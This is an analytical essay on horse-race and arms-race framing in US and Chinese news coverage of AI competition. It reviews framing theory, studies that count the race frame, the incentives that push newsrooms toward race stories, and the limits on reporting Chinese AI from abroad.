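# Horse-Race Framing in Reporting on the US-China AI Competition: Incentives, Measurements and Policy Effects

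## What horse-race framing is and how it came to AI

Horse-race framing is coverage organised around who is ahead, by how much and who is gaining, rather than around what is at stake. The term comes from election reporting, and journalists now often cover artificial intelligence (AI) in the United States and China the same way. In April 2026 the *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (Stanford HAI), put the gap between the best American and best Chinese models at 2.7%. About two weeks later the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), the US Commerce Department unit that tests AI models, put the gap at about eight months. Both figures concern frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, and a later section explains why they look so different.

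Outlets in both countries reported the Stanford figure as news of a race. Fortune (2026) wrote that China had "taken a bite out of the U.S.'s lead". Caixin Global (2026), the English-language service of a Chinese business publisher, announced "a new phase in the global AI race", though its article immediately turned to data centres and the labour market. A single story can use more than one frame, which makes race coverage harder to count.

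### Frames, races and stakes

*Framing* (Entman, 1993) gave what became the standard definition of a frame in the study of news. To frame a subject is to select some aspects of it and make them more noticeable, meaningful or memorable, in a way that promotes a particular view of what the problem is, what caused it, how to judge those involved and what to do about it. Entman's example was the Cold War frame in American foreign news. Reporters picked out certain civil wars as problems, named communist rebels as the cause, condemned their aggression and presented US support for the other side as the solution.

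A frame can change people's choices without saying anything false. Entman illustrated this with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When the first programme was described as saving 200 people for certain, 72% preferred it to a gamble with the same average result, compared with 22% when it was described as letting 400 people die. Entman concluded that what a frame leaves out may matter as much as what it includes. He also warned that finding a frame in a text does not prove that it influenced anyone, because readers bring their own beliefs. This warning applies to AI coverage, where counting race headlines is far easier than showing how they affect readers.

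Suppose a Chinese company releases a new AI model that anyone can download. One newspaper could run the headline "Chinese lab cuts America's AI lead to four months" and another "Free AI model finds software flaws in minutes, and nobody can recall it", and both could be accurate. To write the first story, a reporter needs the new model's score, the best American model's score and an expert willing to say whether the trend will last. The second requires interviews with people who defend computer networks, people who might use the model at work, and a lawyer who knows who would be liable for the damage. A reporter could write the first story without knowing what either model is for, and its readers might not learn whether a four-month lead is large.

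Arms-race framing goes further than horse-race framing by presenting the competition as a security contest in which losing would be dangerous. An arms-race version of the same story would add that America's lead helps keep the country safe and that the release has put that lead at risk. Arms-race stories also tend to fit Entman's definition of a frame more completely. A horse-race story often reports only the standings, without naming a culprit or a remedy. An arms-race story usually has all the parts: the problem is falling behind, the cause is the rival's effort or one's own delay, the judgement is that the rival cannot be trusted with the lead, and the remedy is to speed up or hold the rival back. Writers move easily from one frame to the other because they can use the standings as evidence of the danger.

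### From election coverage to AI

The Journalist's Resource's *'Horse race' reporting of elections can harm voters, candidates, news outlets* (2019), a research review, uses the term for reporting that concentrates on who is winning or losing instead of on policy. The metaphor comes from racing, where a horse's place matters more to its backers than its time. According to the American Press Institute, newspapers already discussed the likely outcome of campaigns in the 1800s, but the modern fixation dates to the 1970s, when news organisations began to sponsor their own polls. In a study described in the Social Science Research Council's *The Role of the Mass Media in Presidential Campaigns*, the contest between the candidates took up half or more of the 1976 election coverage at every outlet.

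Polls helped horse-race framing spread because, as The Journalist's Resource (2022) pointed out, they let journalists put a number on each candidate's support. AI reporting has a similar measure in the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks on which testers score and compare models. Each new model comes with a table of scores, which gives reporters new numbers to compare, as weekly polls do during a campaign.

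The best-known slogan against horse-race coverage is "Not the odds, but the stakes". In March 2023, Jay Rosen, a journalism professor at New York University, urged reporters preparing for the 2024 election to follow it, according to Freedom Forum's *Horse Race Journalism*. He meant that they should focus less on each candidate's chances and more on how the result would affect American democracy.

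Andy Lee Roth and Shealeigh Voitl applied the slogan to AI in October 2024, in the Reynolds Journalism Institute's *Jockeying for attention*. They wrote that news reports often present AI developments as races between companies or nations, which the fastest will win. Election researchers had found that horse-race stories tend to exaggerate the leader's strengths and the trailing candidate's weaknesses, and Roth and Voitl saw the same tendency in technology news. Their example was a *Wall Street Journal* article on how Apple "fell behind in the AI arms race", in which a developer said the voice assistant Siri was the last thing Apple had been first on.

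They offered reporters five pieces of advice. The first was to be wary of treating every development as an advance. They quoted Sayash Kapoor, co-author of the book *AI Snake Oil*, who objects to the horse-race metaphor because horses on a track progress in a straight line and AI does not, so projecting recent gains forward can mislead. They also told reporters to investigate how people actually use AI systems and how this affects safety, work and the environment, and to give more space to regulators and their proposals. The fourth piece of advice was to look for bias in the systems, for instance by asking how a system will shift power and whether the people it affects will know that it is running. The last was to emphasise collaboration over competition.

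Roth and Voitl wrote guidance and did not measure AI coverage or test its effects on readers. Their evidence of harm comes from elections, and only some of it clearly applies to AI. The point about attention applies well, since a reporter who spends the day on rankings has less attention left for anything else. But an election has a known end date and rules for determining the winner, so "who is ahead?" has a more definite meaning there than in AI. Election coverage can also change the result directly by influencing how people vote or whether they vote at all. Readers of AI news have no such vote, so if race stories affect the course of AI, they probably do so through officials, investors and company executives.

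Another objection to the advice on collaboration is that if two governments really are competing, a reporter who sets out to highlight their cooperation is also framing the subject, in the opposite direction. Entman had suggested a more demanding standard, that journalists make two or more interpretations of a problem equally prominent and equally easy for an inattentive reader to grasp. A story with one dominant frame and a few scattered contrary facts would not meet it.

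### From China's 2017 plan to America's 2025 plan

The race story has official sources as well as journalistic ones. On 20 July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, released a national AI strategy, available in English as DigiChina's *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017). The plan called for China to be in step with the most advanced countries by 2020, to lead the world in some technologies and applications by 2025, and to be "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. It described AI as "a new focus of international competition" and discussed building a first-mover advantage. It also acknowledged that China was behind, lacking major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and having far too few leading researchers. Much of the rest of the plan deals with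 domestic matters such as an ageing population, medical care and slowing growth, which Western writers rarely mention when they cite the 2030 goal.

American officials cited China's AI ambitions when they restricted its access to advanced chips. On 7 October 2022 the US government announced broad new export controls, which are government limits on selling listed goods or technology abroad, covering advanced chips and the machines that make them. Such chips are the main source of compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models. Under the rules described in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), exporters would need licences to supply Chinese supercomputers and advanced chip factories, with a presumption of refusal for factories owned by Chinese companies.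 Thea Rozman Kendler, then the assistant secretary responsible for export administration, said that China "seeks to become a world leader in artificial intelligence by 2030".

The justification she and her colleagues gave was mostly that China was using these chips for weapons, military planning and the surveillance of its own citizens. Their case resembled arms-race framing as described above, except that nobody in the announcement claimed that the United States was a certain number of months ahead or needed to stay ahead.

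Horse-race framing of AI became much more prominent after 20 January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. R1 was open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run its trained parameters. It performed well against more expensive systems, and Stanford HAI reports that major American technology stocks temporarily lost more than a trillion dollars in value afterwards.

Six months later the race became the stated premise of American policy. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), released on 23 July under the heading "Winning the Race", opens by stating that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial ...". Its signatories, Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio, argue that whoever has the largest "AI ecosystem" will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits, and compare the task to winning the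 space race. The White House's *AI Action Plan* web page repeats the passage almost word for word but replaces "military" with "security". President Trump launched the plan at an event called "Winning the AI Race".

The plan's introduction doesn't name an opponent. China appears later, for example in a section on countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies, and *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (Ford, 2025) describes the whole document as being about supremacy in the race with China. The introduction is also vague about what winning would mean. It comes closest to defining victory when it says that America should have the largest AI ecosystem, that American technology should be the world's "gold standard" and that allies should build on it. The remedies are much more specific, beginning with the removal of regulations that the plan describes as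 burdensome. The first few pages contain all four of Entman's elements, which makes the plan a fuller example of a frame than most newspaper stories about AI.

### The case for the race frame

Senior officials in both China and the US describe their AI aims as competitive and spend public money accordingly. China's State Council wrote in 2017 of seizing the "strategic initiative" in international AI development. AFP's *Trump admin unveils AI strategy to maintain US dominance* (2025) quotes Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, as saying in July 2025, "We believe we're in an AI race". Journalists therefore did not invent the competition, and a reporter who ignored it would omit part of the story.

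Relative position also matters for some decisions. An official deciding whether to license a chip sale needs to know roughly how far behind the buyer's country is and how much the chips would help it catch up. The White House told the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies to keep comparing how widely American, competing and hostile security establishments have adopted AI, since an army's strength depends on what the other side has. According to its parent body, NIST (the National Institute of Standards and Technology), CAISI's duties include assessing "the state of international AI competition". Relative position may matter for technical standards too. If developers around the world settle on one country's open-weight models as the base for their own products, the country in second place gains little from having built models that are nearly as good.

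Supporters of the race idea also claim, according to the summary in Axios' *AI's global race in the dark*, that the two countries are competing to make the main research breakthroughs, set the technology's standards and be first to artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI is AI that matches people across most intellectual work, though definitions differ. Supporters add that the world must choose between American AI with democratic values and Chinese AI controlled by the Communist Party. If being first to AGI brought a lasting advantage, even a lead of a few months could matter a great deal, and close attention to who is ahead would be justified.

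Axios objected that this race has no clear prize or finish line. Anyone could understand the goal of building an atomic bomb before Hitler or putting a man on the moon, the article argued, but AI companies cannot agree on what counts as "smart". It added that new methods spread through the industry so quickly that a small lead matters little. The objection applies more to claims about winning than to claims about being ahead. Car makers also compete without a finish line, and it still makes sense to ask which of them sells more cars. But knowing who is ahead is useful only to someone whose decision depends on rank. A hospital choosing a diagnostic tool, or a regulator asking whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, needs to know what the model can do, regardless of where its maker ranks.

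## How common the race frame is in AI coverage

Published counts of the race frame range from about 1% to about half of articles. Most of that spread comes from what the researchers counted and which articles they searched, so the figures mean little without their definitions. The main counts usually measure "competition", a category that covers anything from a military build-up to two companies bidding for the same engineers. None of them measures horse-race framing in the strict sense of who is ahead and by how much.

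### Counts of 1.3% and 48%

In August 2020, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University published *Mainframes*, a study of more than 4,000 English-language articles from 2012 to 2019 in the news agency Reuters, the military affairs site Defense One and the journal Foreign Affairs. The researchers looked for a competition frame, which they defined as any portrayal of AI development as a race between governments, companies or others. Phrases such as "arms race", "Sputnik moment", "battle for talent" and "two-man contest" counted. The number of articles with the frame grew over the period, but their share of all AI articles peaked in 2015. CSET took this as a sign that reporting on AI had become more varied.

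A much larger follow-up, *Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021), searched 7.9 million articles from 2012 to 2020 in the LexisNexis news database and found 125,567 that mentioned AI. A program then looked for competition terms, such as "arms race", "battle", "rivalry" or "superiority", within 20 characters of a mention of AI. It also searched for three other frames: killer robots, a world without work and an economic gold rush. Competition was the most common frame, with 728 articles in 2020, about as many as the other three combined but only 1.3% of that year's AI coverage. More than 95% of the AI articles from the whole period had none of the four frames, and many were plain financial reporting or company news. A later study, *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media*, likewise found that a "techno-capitalist" frame dominated AI news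 worldwide.

Many of the AI articles that Imbrie and colleagues searched were company press releases. The distribution service PR Newswire supplied 28% of the articles, and two similar services, PRWeb and Business Wire, supplied another 15%. The New York Times supplied about 3%. Its 105 competition articles were roughly 3% of its own AI coverage, calculated from the study's rounded figures, compared with about 1% for PR Newswire. The database lacked The Wall Street Journal and The Washington Post, and the researchers warned that adding or removing sources would change their results.

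The search terms also missed some articles. The researchers read a sample of 250 and found six that arguably belonged to one of the four frames but that the program had not flagged. They considered this a small number, but it is 2.4% of the sample, and the program had found a frame in only 2.6% of all AI articles. The true share could therefore be nearly twice the published one. The sample is too small to confirm this, and race stories would still be a small minority even if the share were doubled.

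Xie and Jiang (2025) report a very different number in *Digital technology races between China and the US*, based on 2,106 reports in The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal. They gave each report one of four frames and classed 48% as competition, 25% as threat, 22% as confrontation and 5% as cooperation. The Journal used the competition frame in 57% of its reports and the Times in 39%, while the Times used the threat and confrontation frames more often. Xie and Jiang give their period as 2016 to 2023, but their yearly figures stop at 2020 and already add up to all 2,106 reports, so the results probably describe coverage from before ChatGPT.

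The 1.3% and 48% figures can both be right. Xie and Jiang collected only reports on China's digital technology, which American editors often treat as a rivalry, and they included 5G networks, cloud computing and blockchain as well as AI. Their scheme had no category for reports without a frame, so even a story about a Chinese phone maker's sales had to be coded as a threat, a contest, a partnership or a confrontation. Nearly 400 of their competition reports were about multinational companies competing in the market, and excluding those lowers the 48% to about 29%.

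The two studies suggest that the race frame was rare in 2010s AI coverage as a whole, because most of that coverage was company news, but very common in what the leading American papers wrote about Chinese technology. Washington officials probably read more of the latter, so the low overall figure is weak evidence that the frame lacked influence.

### Who voices the frame

In its first study, CSET also examined what writers and speakers used the competition frame for. Most used it to explain the state of the world. A growing share used it either to argue for a change of course, which CSET called motivation, or to criticise the frame itself. Both uses were more common in Defense One, which publishes opinion and analysis alongside news, than in Reuters. The Americans most often associated with the motivational use came from the technology industry, the Senate and the Defense Department. The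 foreign institutions most often associated with it were the French and Russian governments.

In the larger study, competition articles mentioned Donald Trump more than any other person and Google more than any other organisation. AI companies accounted for 36% of the organisations mentioned in these articles, the US government for 17% and universities for less than 6%. Many "AI race" stories in the count were about business rivals and had little to do with China, as Google's prominence suggests. Xie and Jiang recorded who put the frame forward in each report and found a similar ranking. Companies did so in 43% of the reports, governments in 31%, experts and scholars in 10% and members of the public in about 1%.

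*Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence* (Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker, 2025) shows that counting the names in an article is a poor way to learn who is speaking. The study used two methods to analyse 2,594 articles published in eight Swiss, German, British and American newspapers between November 2020 and November 2022. Eleven trained coders read the articles and noted who put forward each interpretation of AI, while a program picked out the people and organisations that appeared as grammatical subjects. Politicians made up 32.8% of the voices according to the program, but 3.2% according to the coders. The share for journalists was 14.6% according to the program and 62.6% according to the coders.

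The program could not distinguish a politician who argued something from one the article only mentioned. It also tended to miss reporters, who seldom name themselves in their own stories. The finding about Trump therefore shows that he appeared in many competition articles, but not that he introduced the idea of a race. Someone else in the story or the reporter could have done so, and the hand-coded results make the reporter a strong candidate.

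### Chinese, American and other coverage compared

Nguyen and Hekman (2022), in *A 'New Arms Race'?*, compared 3,055 texts from The Washington Post and the South China Morning Post, an English-language newspaper in Hong Kong, using manual and automated analysis. The newspapers gave similar accounts of what AI could do but portrayed risks and conflicts differently. The Post appeared more critical of AI, while the Morning Post presented it as a driver of economic growth and global influence. Nguyen and Hekman studied how each newspaper portrays the competition for AI leadership, so their results are better evidence of the tone of that coverage than of how common it is.

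Chinese official media may frame AI differently for domestic and foreign readers. In *Narrating DeepSeek to the Self and the Other*, Lupano (2025) studied 27 Chinese commentaries and 15 Italian articles about DeepSeek, published in early 2025 in the online editions of People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper. The Chinese commentaries emphasised the duty of private companies to support modernisation under the Party's direction. The Italian articles were more assertive, portraying China as a "technological powerhouse" and stressing its global competitiveness. Both editions also presented China as a cooperative partner of developing countries. If this pattern holds more widely, Chinese official media use the race frame more for foreign readers than for domestic ones, but a sample of 42 texts about one company is too small and narrow to establish that.

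In the United States, the *Columbia Journalism Review* observed in 2025 that much of the DeepSeek coverage had viewed the story through geopolitics. It compared this with the reaction of the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who called DeepSeek "AI's Sputnik moment". This is an informed impression from people who follow the press closely, and it fits the headlines, but it doesn't include a figure for the share of coverage that used this frame.

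For *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) collected 12,924 articles from twelve English-language outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East. Of these, 8,924 were about AI and the rest served as a comparison. They used two language models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, to state the moral of each story and reduce it to a few keywords. The morals of North American stories leaned towards "risk", "greed" and "bias", while "progress", "collaboration" and "competitiveness" were more common in stories from elsewhere. The result for "competitiveness" is some evidence that North American papers are not unusually attached to the race frame.

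Piper and Pearman attribute most of this caution to general negativity in North American news. AI stories there were 15.1 percentage points more likely than those elsewhere to carry a cautionary moral, but adjusting for sentiment reduced the gap to 5.0 points. The researchers also estimated that 33% of North American AI stories were negative, compared with 41% of the other North American articles in their collection, so AI coverage did not seem especially harsh.

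The size of that drop is open to doubt. The sentiment prompts in the paper's appendix are about how a story portrays AI, and a story whose moral is that AI is risky will usually portray AI badly. Adjusting for sentiment therefore removes some of the caution itself, whatever its cause. The comparison articles raise a related problem, because the researchers had rejected them as not being about AI. If the same prompts were used for those articles, it is unclear what a "negative" result meant.

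*Disappointment or hype?* (2026), a Utrecht University study of three prominent US dailies, also found that AI coverage tended to be cautious, emphasising everyday uses and current effects over speculation about the future. The tone was more positive when the only people discussing a tool were its developers or vendors. Neither this study nor Piper and Pearman's rules out a large amount of race framing, because a reporter can doubt that chatbots will transform medicine and still write, in the same article, that America must not fall behind China.

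### The argument about anti-Asian tropes

Kerry McInerney, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, argues in *Yellow Techno-Peril* (*Big Data & Society*, 2024) that American talk of an AI arms race with China reuses older anti-Asian ideas. One is the "Yellow Peril", the fear that East Asian peoples threaten Western civilisation. She connects it with the political scientist Samuel Huntington's thesis of a "clash of civilizations", which encourages people to see a contest over technology as one between incompatible cultures.

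McInerney's evidence is a critical reading of arms-race rhetoric and its history. This method can show that present-day language resembles older language and can pick up insinuations that a list of search terms would miss, but it cannot measure how often such language appears in the news. The tropes also do not seem necessary for a race story. The "Sputnik moment" and the "Cold War", both on CSET's list of competition phrases, come from the rivalry with the Soviet Union, and reporters also write about races between Google and its American competitors. Her argument is more persuasive on why a Chinese lead might seem especially sinister to some Americans than on why journalists write about races at all. One could test it by comparing how the same newspapers describe Chinese, Russian and European advances of similar importance, using coders who do not know which country each passage concerns.

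### How three methods would classify one article

The invented headline "Chinese lab cuts America's AI lead to four months" is almost pure horse-race framing, but it contains none of the terms that Imbrie and colleagues give as examples of their search list. A dictionary count like theirs could miss the article unless "race" or "rivalry" appeared near "AI" in the text below the headline. It could also include a notice about a school's "AI competition". Dictionary methods apply one rule to millions of articles and anyone can repeat them, but they match words regardless of what the story is about.

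Human coders would understand the headline, but how they recorded it would depend on the categories available. Zai and colleagues had no category for races. They coded international competition under "economic consequences", as favourable when an article stresses a country's strength and unfavourable when it portrays the country as lagging. The headline would therefore be coded as economic pessimism, along with stories about job losses. Under Xie and Jiang's scheme, coders would have to choose between competition and threat, and two sensible people could choose differently. Even after three rounds of test coding, Zai and colleagues' coders reached an agreement score of 0.70 on frames, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

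A language model can consider context across thousands of articles, but its answer also depends on the categories. Under Piper and Pearman's scheme, the story would count as cautionary if the model chose "security" as its moral keyword, as an innovation story if it chose "progress", and as neither if it chose "competitiveness". The results also depend on which model is used. GPT-4o's odds of giving an article a cautionary keyword were about half of Gemini's, a difference nearly as large as the one between Chinese and North American outlets. Piper and Pearman allowed for this by using both models and varying their prompts, which protects the comparison between regions but does not show which model classified a particular article correctly.

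Results for tone can also depend on the method. Zai and colleagues found that "progress" was the most common frame whether people or software did the coding. But the human coders classified most of those passages as favourable to AI, while the software, which relied on combinations of words, classified most of them as unfavourable.

### What nobody has measured

The largest gap in this research is recent coverage. The articles Piper and Pearman studied end in September 2024, and the data in the two CSET studies end in 2019 and 2020, all before DeepSeek's R1 and the White House plan that made "Winning the Race" official policy. Nobody appears to have published the share of AI coverage in 2025 and 2026 that uses horse-race framing in the strict sense. Claims that such framing now dominates the news rest on examples, though they may be true.

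The tools for a proper count of the race frame in AI coverage already exist. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) assembled 42,853 news articles from many countries to study which harms the media emphasise, although only 549 came from China. *The Construction of US-China Strategic Competition* (2026) used Google's Gemini to classify more than 100,000 American and Chinese documents from 2001 to 2025, tracing how each country came to describe the other as a rival. A similar study of AI news would need to separate contests between countries from contests between companies, and stories organised around who is ahead from those that use "race" once in passing. It would also need to include Chinese-language newspapers, which most of these studies left out.

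The counts also aren't weighted by readership, so a press release that hardly anyone opened counts as much as a front-page story. If race stories attract more readers than other AI news, the frame would be more common in what people read than in any of these samples.

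## Why newsrooms favour race stories

Editors may run race stories because readers want them, or because reporters can produce them quickly and safely. If reader demand is the main reason, editors who drop these stories will lose readers. If convenience is the main reason, giving reporters more time and better access to sources could change the coverage. Almost all the research on this question concerns elections, and some of its findings apply poorly to coverage of AI.

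### What readers open

Shortly before the 2000 presidential election, Shanto Iyengar, Helmut Norpoth and Kyu Hahn gave American voters a CD-ROM with a large collection of campaign news. Software on it recorded which reports they opened and how long they spent on them. According to The Monkey Cage, a political science blog, voters favoured reports on the horse race and on strategy, and strategy reports were especially popular with the politically engaged. Iyengar and his colleagues published the study in 2004 with the subtitle "The Horserace Sells", and attributed the appeal of horse-race reports to the uncertainty and suspense of watching candidates compete.

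The participants read at home, much as they normally would, but they knew the software was recording their choices. Trussler and Soroka (2013), in *Consumer Demand for Cynical and Negative News Frames*, avoided this problem by deceiving their participants. They told just over 100 students at McGill University in Montreal that the study was about eye tracking, and asked them to browse a news page for a few minutes, supposedly to calibrate the equipment. Each student saw 30 headlines, drawn at random from 50 recent ones about Canadian politics. There was no eye tracker, and the researchers instead recorded which stories the students opened.

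The students opened 7.6% of the strategy stories they saw and 10.5% of the policy stories, the opposite of the pattern in the CD-ROM study. Trussler and Soroka nevertheless write in their introduction that people "tend to select negative and strategic news frames". Their data contradict this for strategic stories and support it only weakly for negative ones, of which the students opened 10.5%, compared with 8.5% of positive ones. The gap between policy and strategy stories almost disappeared among the students most interested in politics, and it was smaller for Canadians than for foreign students. The table gives the estimated chance that a student opened a story with a neutral headline.

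| Students | Policy story | Strategy story |
|---|---|---|
| Low interest in politics | 11.5% | 4.9% |
| High interest in politics | 9.5% | 8.9% |
| Not Canadian | 12.1% | 5.8% |
| Canadian | 9.5% | 7.4% |

After browsing, the students said in a survey whether they wanted more or less horse-race coverage. Their answers did not predict what they had opened, so an editor can't learn much about demand by asking readers what they want.

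Trussler and Soroka ran their experiment outside a campaign, and they suspect that strategy stories do better during one. AI has no campaign season, so their result may be the better guide to casual readers of AI news, who would then prefer an article about what a model does to one about its rank. This preference seems weaker among readers with a stake in the contest. Andrew Gelman's related idea, mentioned in The Monkey Cage, is that people who follow campaigns have usually already chosen a candidate and mainly want to know whether that candidate will win. Few Americans need to decide which country to support in AI, so by the same reasoning the standings would be the part of the story that is new to them.

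Keen readers also have an influence on newsrooms out of proportion to their numbers. Trexler (2026), in *The Unequal Challenge of Learning from Under-Informative News*, argues that news outlets now depend on a small core audience for most of their clicks and page views, and that editors can track these readers' behaviour article by article. He thinks "prediction-as-news", which treats a forecast as an event in itself, is among the styles that appeal to them. Election polls are the obvious example, but he notes that economic reporting also tends to favour forward-looking indicators over measures of the economy's current state. The core audience for AI news presumably includes investors, engineers and officials, some of whom have a practical use for rankings. No published study appears to have tracked which AI stories they open.

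### What reporters can produce

Race stories give reporters a steady supply of news. A candidate gives much the same speech at every stop, so a journalist who covers policy soon has nothing new to write, while the candidate's position in the polls keeps changing. The Monkey Cage adds that reporters enjoy strategy stories because they can offer their own interpretation instead of repeating the speech. AI coverage has a similar imbalance. Lawyers and regulators may take years to settle who is liable when a model causes damage, and in most weeks there is no development to report, but a reporter can turn a new model's scores into a story the same afternoon.

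Johanna Dunaway and Regina Lawrence studied what leads newspapers to cover politics as a game. They analysed more than 10,000 stories from 259 American newspapers about elections for governor and the US Senate in 2004, 2006 and 2008, and compared the influence of the newsroom (including its ownership), the local media market and the contest itself. The newsroom and the contest both made a difference, which gives some support to the old suspicion that ownership affects the quality of news. But their firmest finding was that newspapers of all kinds covered politics as a game when the contest was close.

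If the same holds for AI, race stories should become more common whenever the gap between American and Chinese models narrows, in non-profit magazines as well as in newspapers owned by large companies. Election polls measure closeness in a unit everyone accepts, the share of voters, but an AI reporter can describe the gap as 2.7% or as eight months, and so has some influence over how close the contest looks.

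Race stories are also safe for reporters to write. Trexler points out that covering politics as a conflict lets reporters give both sides' views while appearing neutral. Comparing scores protects AI reporters in a similar way, because they can write that one model beat another without judging whether either is good for its users.

Iyengar and his colleagues thought journalists could use the appeal of the race to interest readers in other information, for instance by polling voters on the issues and reporting the results as a contest. A reporter covering AI could do the same by ranking American and Chinese models on how easily criminals can misuse them, which would tell readers something about the stakes as well as who is ahead.

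### Suspense and surprise

Iyengar and his colleagues attributed their result to suspense but did not give it a formula. Ely, Frankel and Kamenica (2015), in *Suspense and Surprise*, did. They describe an audience that holds a belief about how something will turn out and revises it rationally as information arrives. Suspense comes before the information and depends on how far the belief could move. Surprise comes afterwards and depends on how far it did move. For a contest with two possible winners, where *p* is the probability the audience gives to one of them:

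- suspense = the square root of the expected value of (next *p* − present *p*)²
- surprise = the square root of (present *p* − previous *p*)²

Ely and colleagues add up the squared changes for both possible winners, which doubles every value but doesn't affect the comparisons below. Their baseline case uses the square root, but they also allow other functions of the squared change, as long as each extra unit adds less than the one before.

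One reader might think American and Chinese labs are equally likely to have the best model a year from now. If a release due next week could move that belief ten percentage points either way, the expected squared change is 0.10², or 0.01. A second reader might be 95% sure that the American labs will be ahead, and the release could move that belief by only one point either way, for an expected squared change of 0.01², or 0.0001. Suspense is the square root of the expected squared change, so by this measure the first reader feels ten times as much suspense as the second.

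An even contest also has more suspense over its whole length. A reader who now gives one side a probability *p* of winning will be at either 0% or 100% once the result is known. Rational readers cannot predict the direction of their next revision, because if they could, they would already have made it. The expected squared changes in their estimate between now and the end therefore add up to *p*(1 − *p*), however the news arrives. The total is 0.25 for a contest at 50% and 0.0475 for one at 95%, about a fifth as much.

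In Ely and colleagues' formula, an even contest has a total uncertainty of 0.25, and resolving it in instalments produces more suspense. A single announcement produces suspense of √0.25, or 0.5. Ten equal instalments produce √0.025 each, or about 1.6 altogether, roughly three times as much. Ely and colleagues consider it a defect that more instalments always mean more suspense, since a novel or a match can be too long. Still, the calculation suggests why a stream of model releases makes a more suspenseful story than one careful comparison a year.

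Lead changes follow from the same arithmetic. Suppose that four releases will settle an even contest. To maximise suspense, the first should leave the audience 75% confident in one side. The second should usually raise that confidence to 85%, with a 15% chance of a reversal that makes the other side the 85% favourite. The third should usually raise confidence in the favourite to 93%, with a 9% chance of a reversal, and the favourite should have a 7% chance of losing at the last. The reversals become rarer but larger. Ely and colleagues call them plot twists and note that in sport they are changes of lead.

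The formula also suggests why spectators with no loyalty to either team often support the one that is behind. A goal by the trailing team makes the rest of the match more suspenseful, and a win for the underdog is more surprising. DeepSeek's R1 was surprising because American technology companies had not expected serious competition from China, and it added suspense by making the contest suddenly look closer. Ely and colleagues find that if a storyteller can choose which outcomes the audience cares about, one of the best designs is a contest between two evenly matched rivals, and their examples include Barcelona against Real Madrid. Reporters create a similar two-sided contest when they group a dozen companies into "America" and "China".

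Newsrooms choose which AI releases to report and how uncertain to make the outcome sound. An article explaining that one side's lead is secure gives readers little reason to come back for the next one. Editors can exploit uncertainty only so far, however, because readers adjust their expectations. Ely and colleagues observe that if a sports channel replayed only matches with comebacks, the comebacks would stop surprising anyone. Similarly, readers who have seen the AI lead "change" every month should learn to discount the next headline. But Ely and colleagues suspect that competition for attention makes restraint harder, because each entertainer wants to be more exciting than the others.

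The formula has some experimental support. In *Expectations about future learning influence moment-to-moment feelings of suspense* (2021), researchers found that the formula helped to explain how much suspense people felt during a task based on blackjack. This does not show why people choose one news story over another. The theory also needs an audience that cares about the result, but not too much. Ely and colleagues give the example of someone awaiting the outcome of surgery, who is in no mood for entertainment. Similarly, a reader who believed that second place in AI meant national ruin would presumably not follow the rankings for entertainment.

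A newsroom with no interest in entertainment might also favour surprises. *What is Newsworthy?* (Armona, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) models an outlet that only wants to help its audience make good decisions. Because airtime is limited, the outlet reports an event when people who missed it would act on a badly mistaken belief. Such events are usually unexpected. When tested against American evening television news from 1968 to 2013, this rule predicted several patterns well, including more coverage of the stock market on days when prices moved a lot. It also accounted for much of the apparent preference for bad unemployment figures over good ones. By this standard, heavy coverage of R1 and light coverage of the tenth model to confirm an existing lead could be good editing.

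The two theories differ most over readers who have no decision to make. In Armona and colleagues' model, a report has value because it changes what someone does. An investor or an official who licenses chip exports may act differently after learning that the gap has narrowed, but most newspaper readers will not, so an outlet trying to help them would have little reason to report who is ahead. Suspense can explain why they read such stories anyway.

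### A contest with no finishing date

The suspense calculations assume that the audience eventually learns who won, as it does in an election, but the AI race has no agreed finish line. If the only question were who will "win AI", a single release should barely change a careful reader's belief, and the theory would predict rather dull coverage.

The AI race has no finishing date, but reporters can ask a smaller question, such as who will have the top-scoring model next month. The next few releases settle it, and then the suspense begins again. Election coverage cannot restart this way, because the winner takes office and the polls lose most of their interest until the next campaign. The lack of a finishing date may therefore keep the AI race in the news longer.

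Who leads an AI ranking in June matters less than which country will benefit most from AI over the next twenty years, and is weak evidence of it. A writer who presents the ranking as news about the final outcome has regular changes to report and a story that seems to have high stakes, and readers may not notice that the ranking and the outcome are different things. Election reporters are less able to do this because a poll is at least about the election it is used to predict.

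### Covering Chinese AI from abroad

Stock markets can turn a model release into general news. When technology shares fell after R1 appeared, the fall was itself news, of the kind that Armona and colleagues found television was more likely to cover. A reporter who has to explain such a fall by the evening can write "China is catching up" more quickly than an account of how cheaper training might affect the demand for chips. But share prices reflect what traders expect companies to earn, so they could fall because AI had become cheaper for everyone, even if no country had overtaken another.

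Reporters' distance from the people they cover adds to the problem. Viola Zhou, who covers China's technology industry for Rest of World, told the *Columbia Journalism Review* in 2025 that foreign outlets find it very hard to get journalist visas for China, and that Chinese citizens are not usually allowed to work there as foreign correspondents. Few reporters can therefore work in China. Most, including Zhou, cover it from elsewhere by telephone and by following people online.

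Chinese founders are also reluctant to talk. Zhou said the head of a successful American company will appear on television the next day, but a Chinese entrepreneur has to avoid attention because it is dangerous for business. Most domestic outlets are state-run, so an interview with one is unlikely to sound critical of the authorities. Entrepreneurs cannot control what foreign media publish, and they fear that whatever they say "becomes part of a US-China story". Their silence probably makes that outcome more likely, because reporters who cannot reach a company have to rely on its published scores and on American executives and analysts, who talk about what the release means for America.

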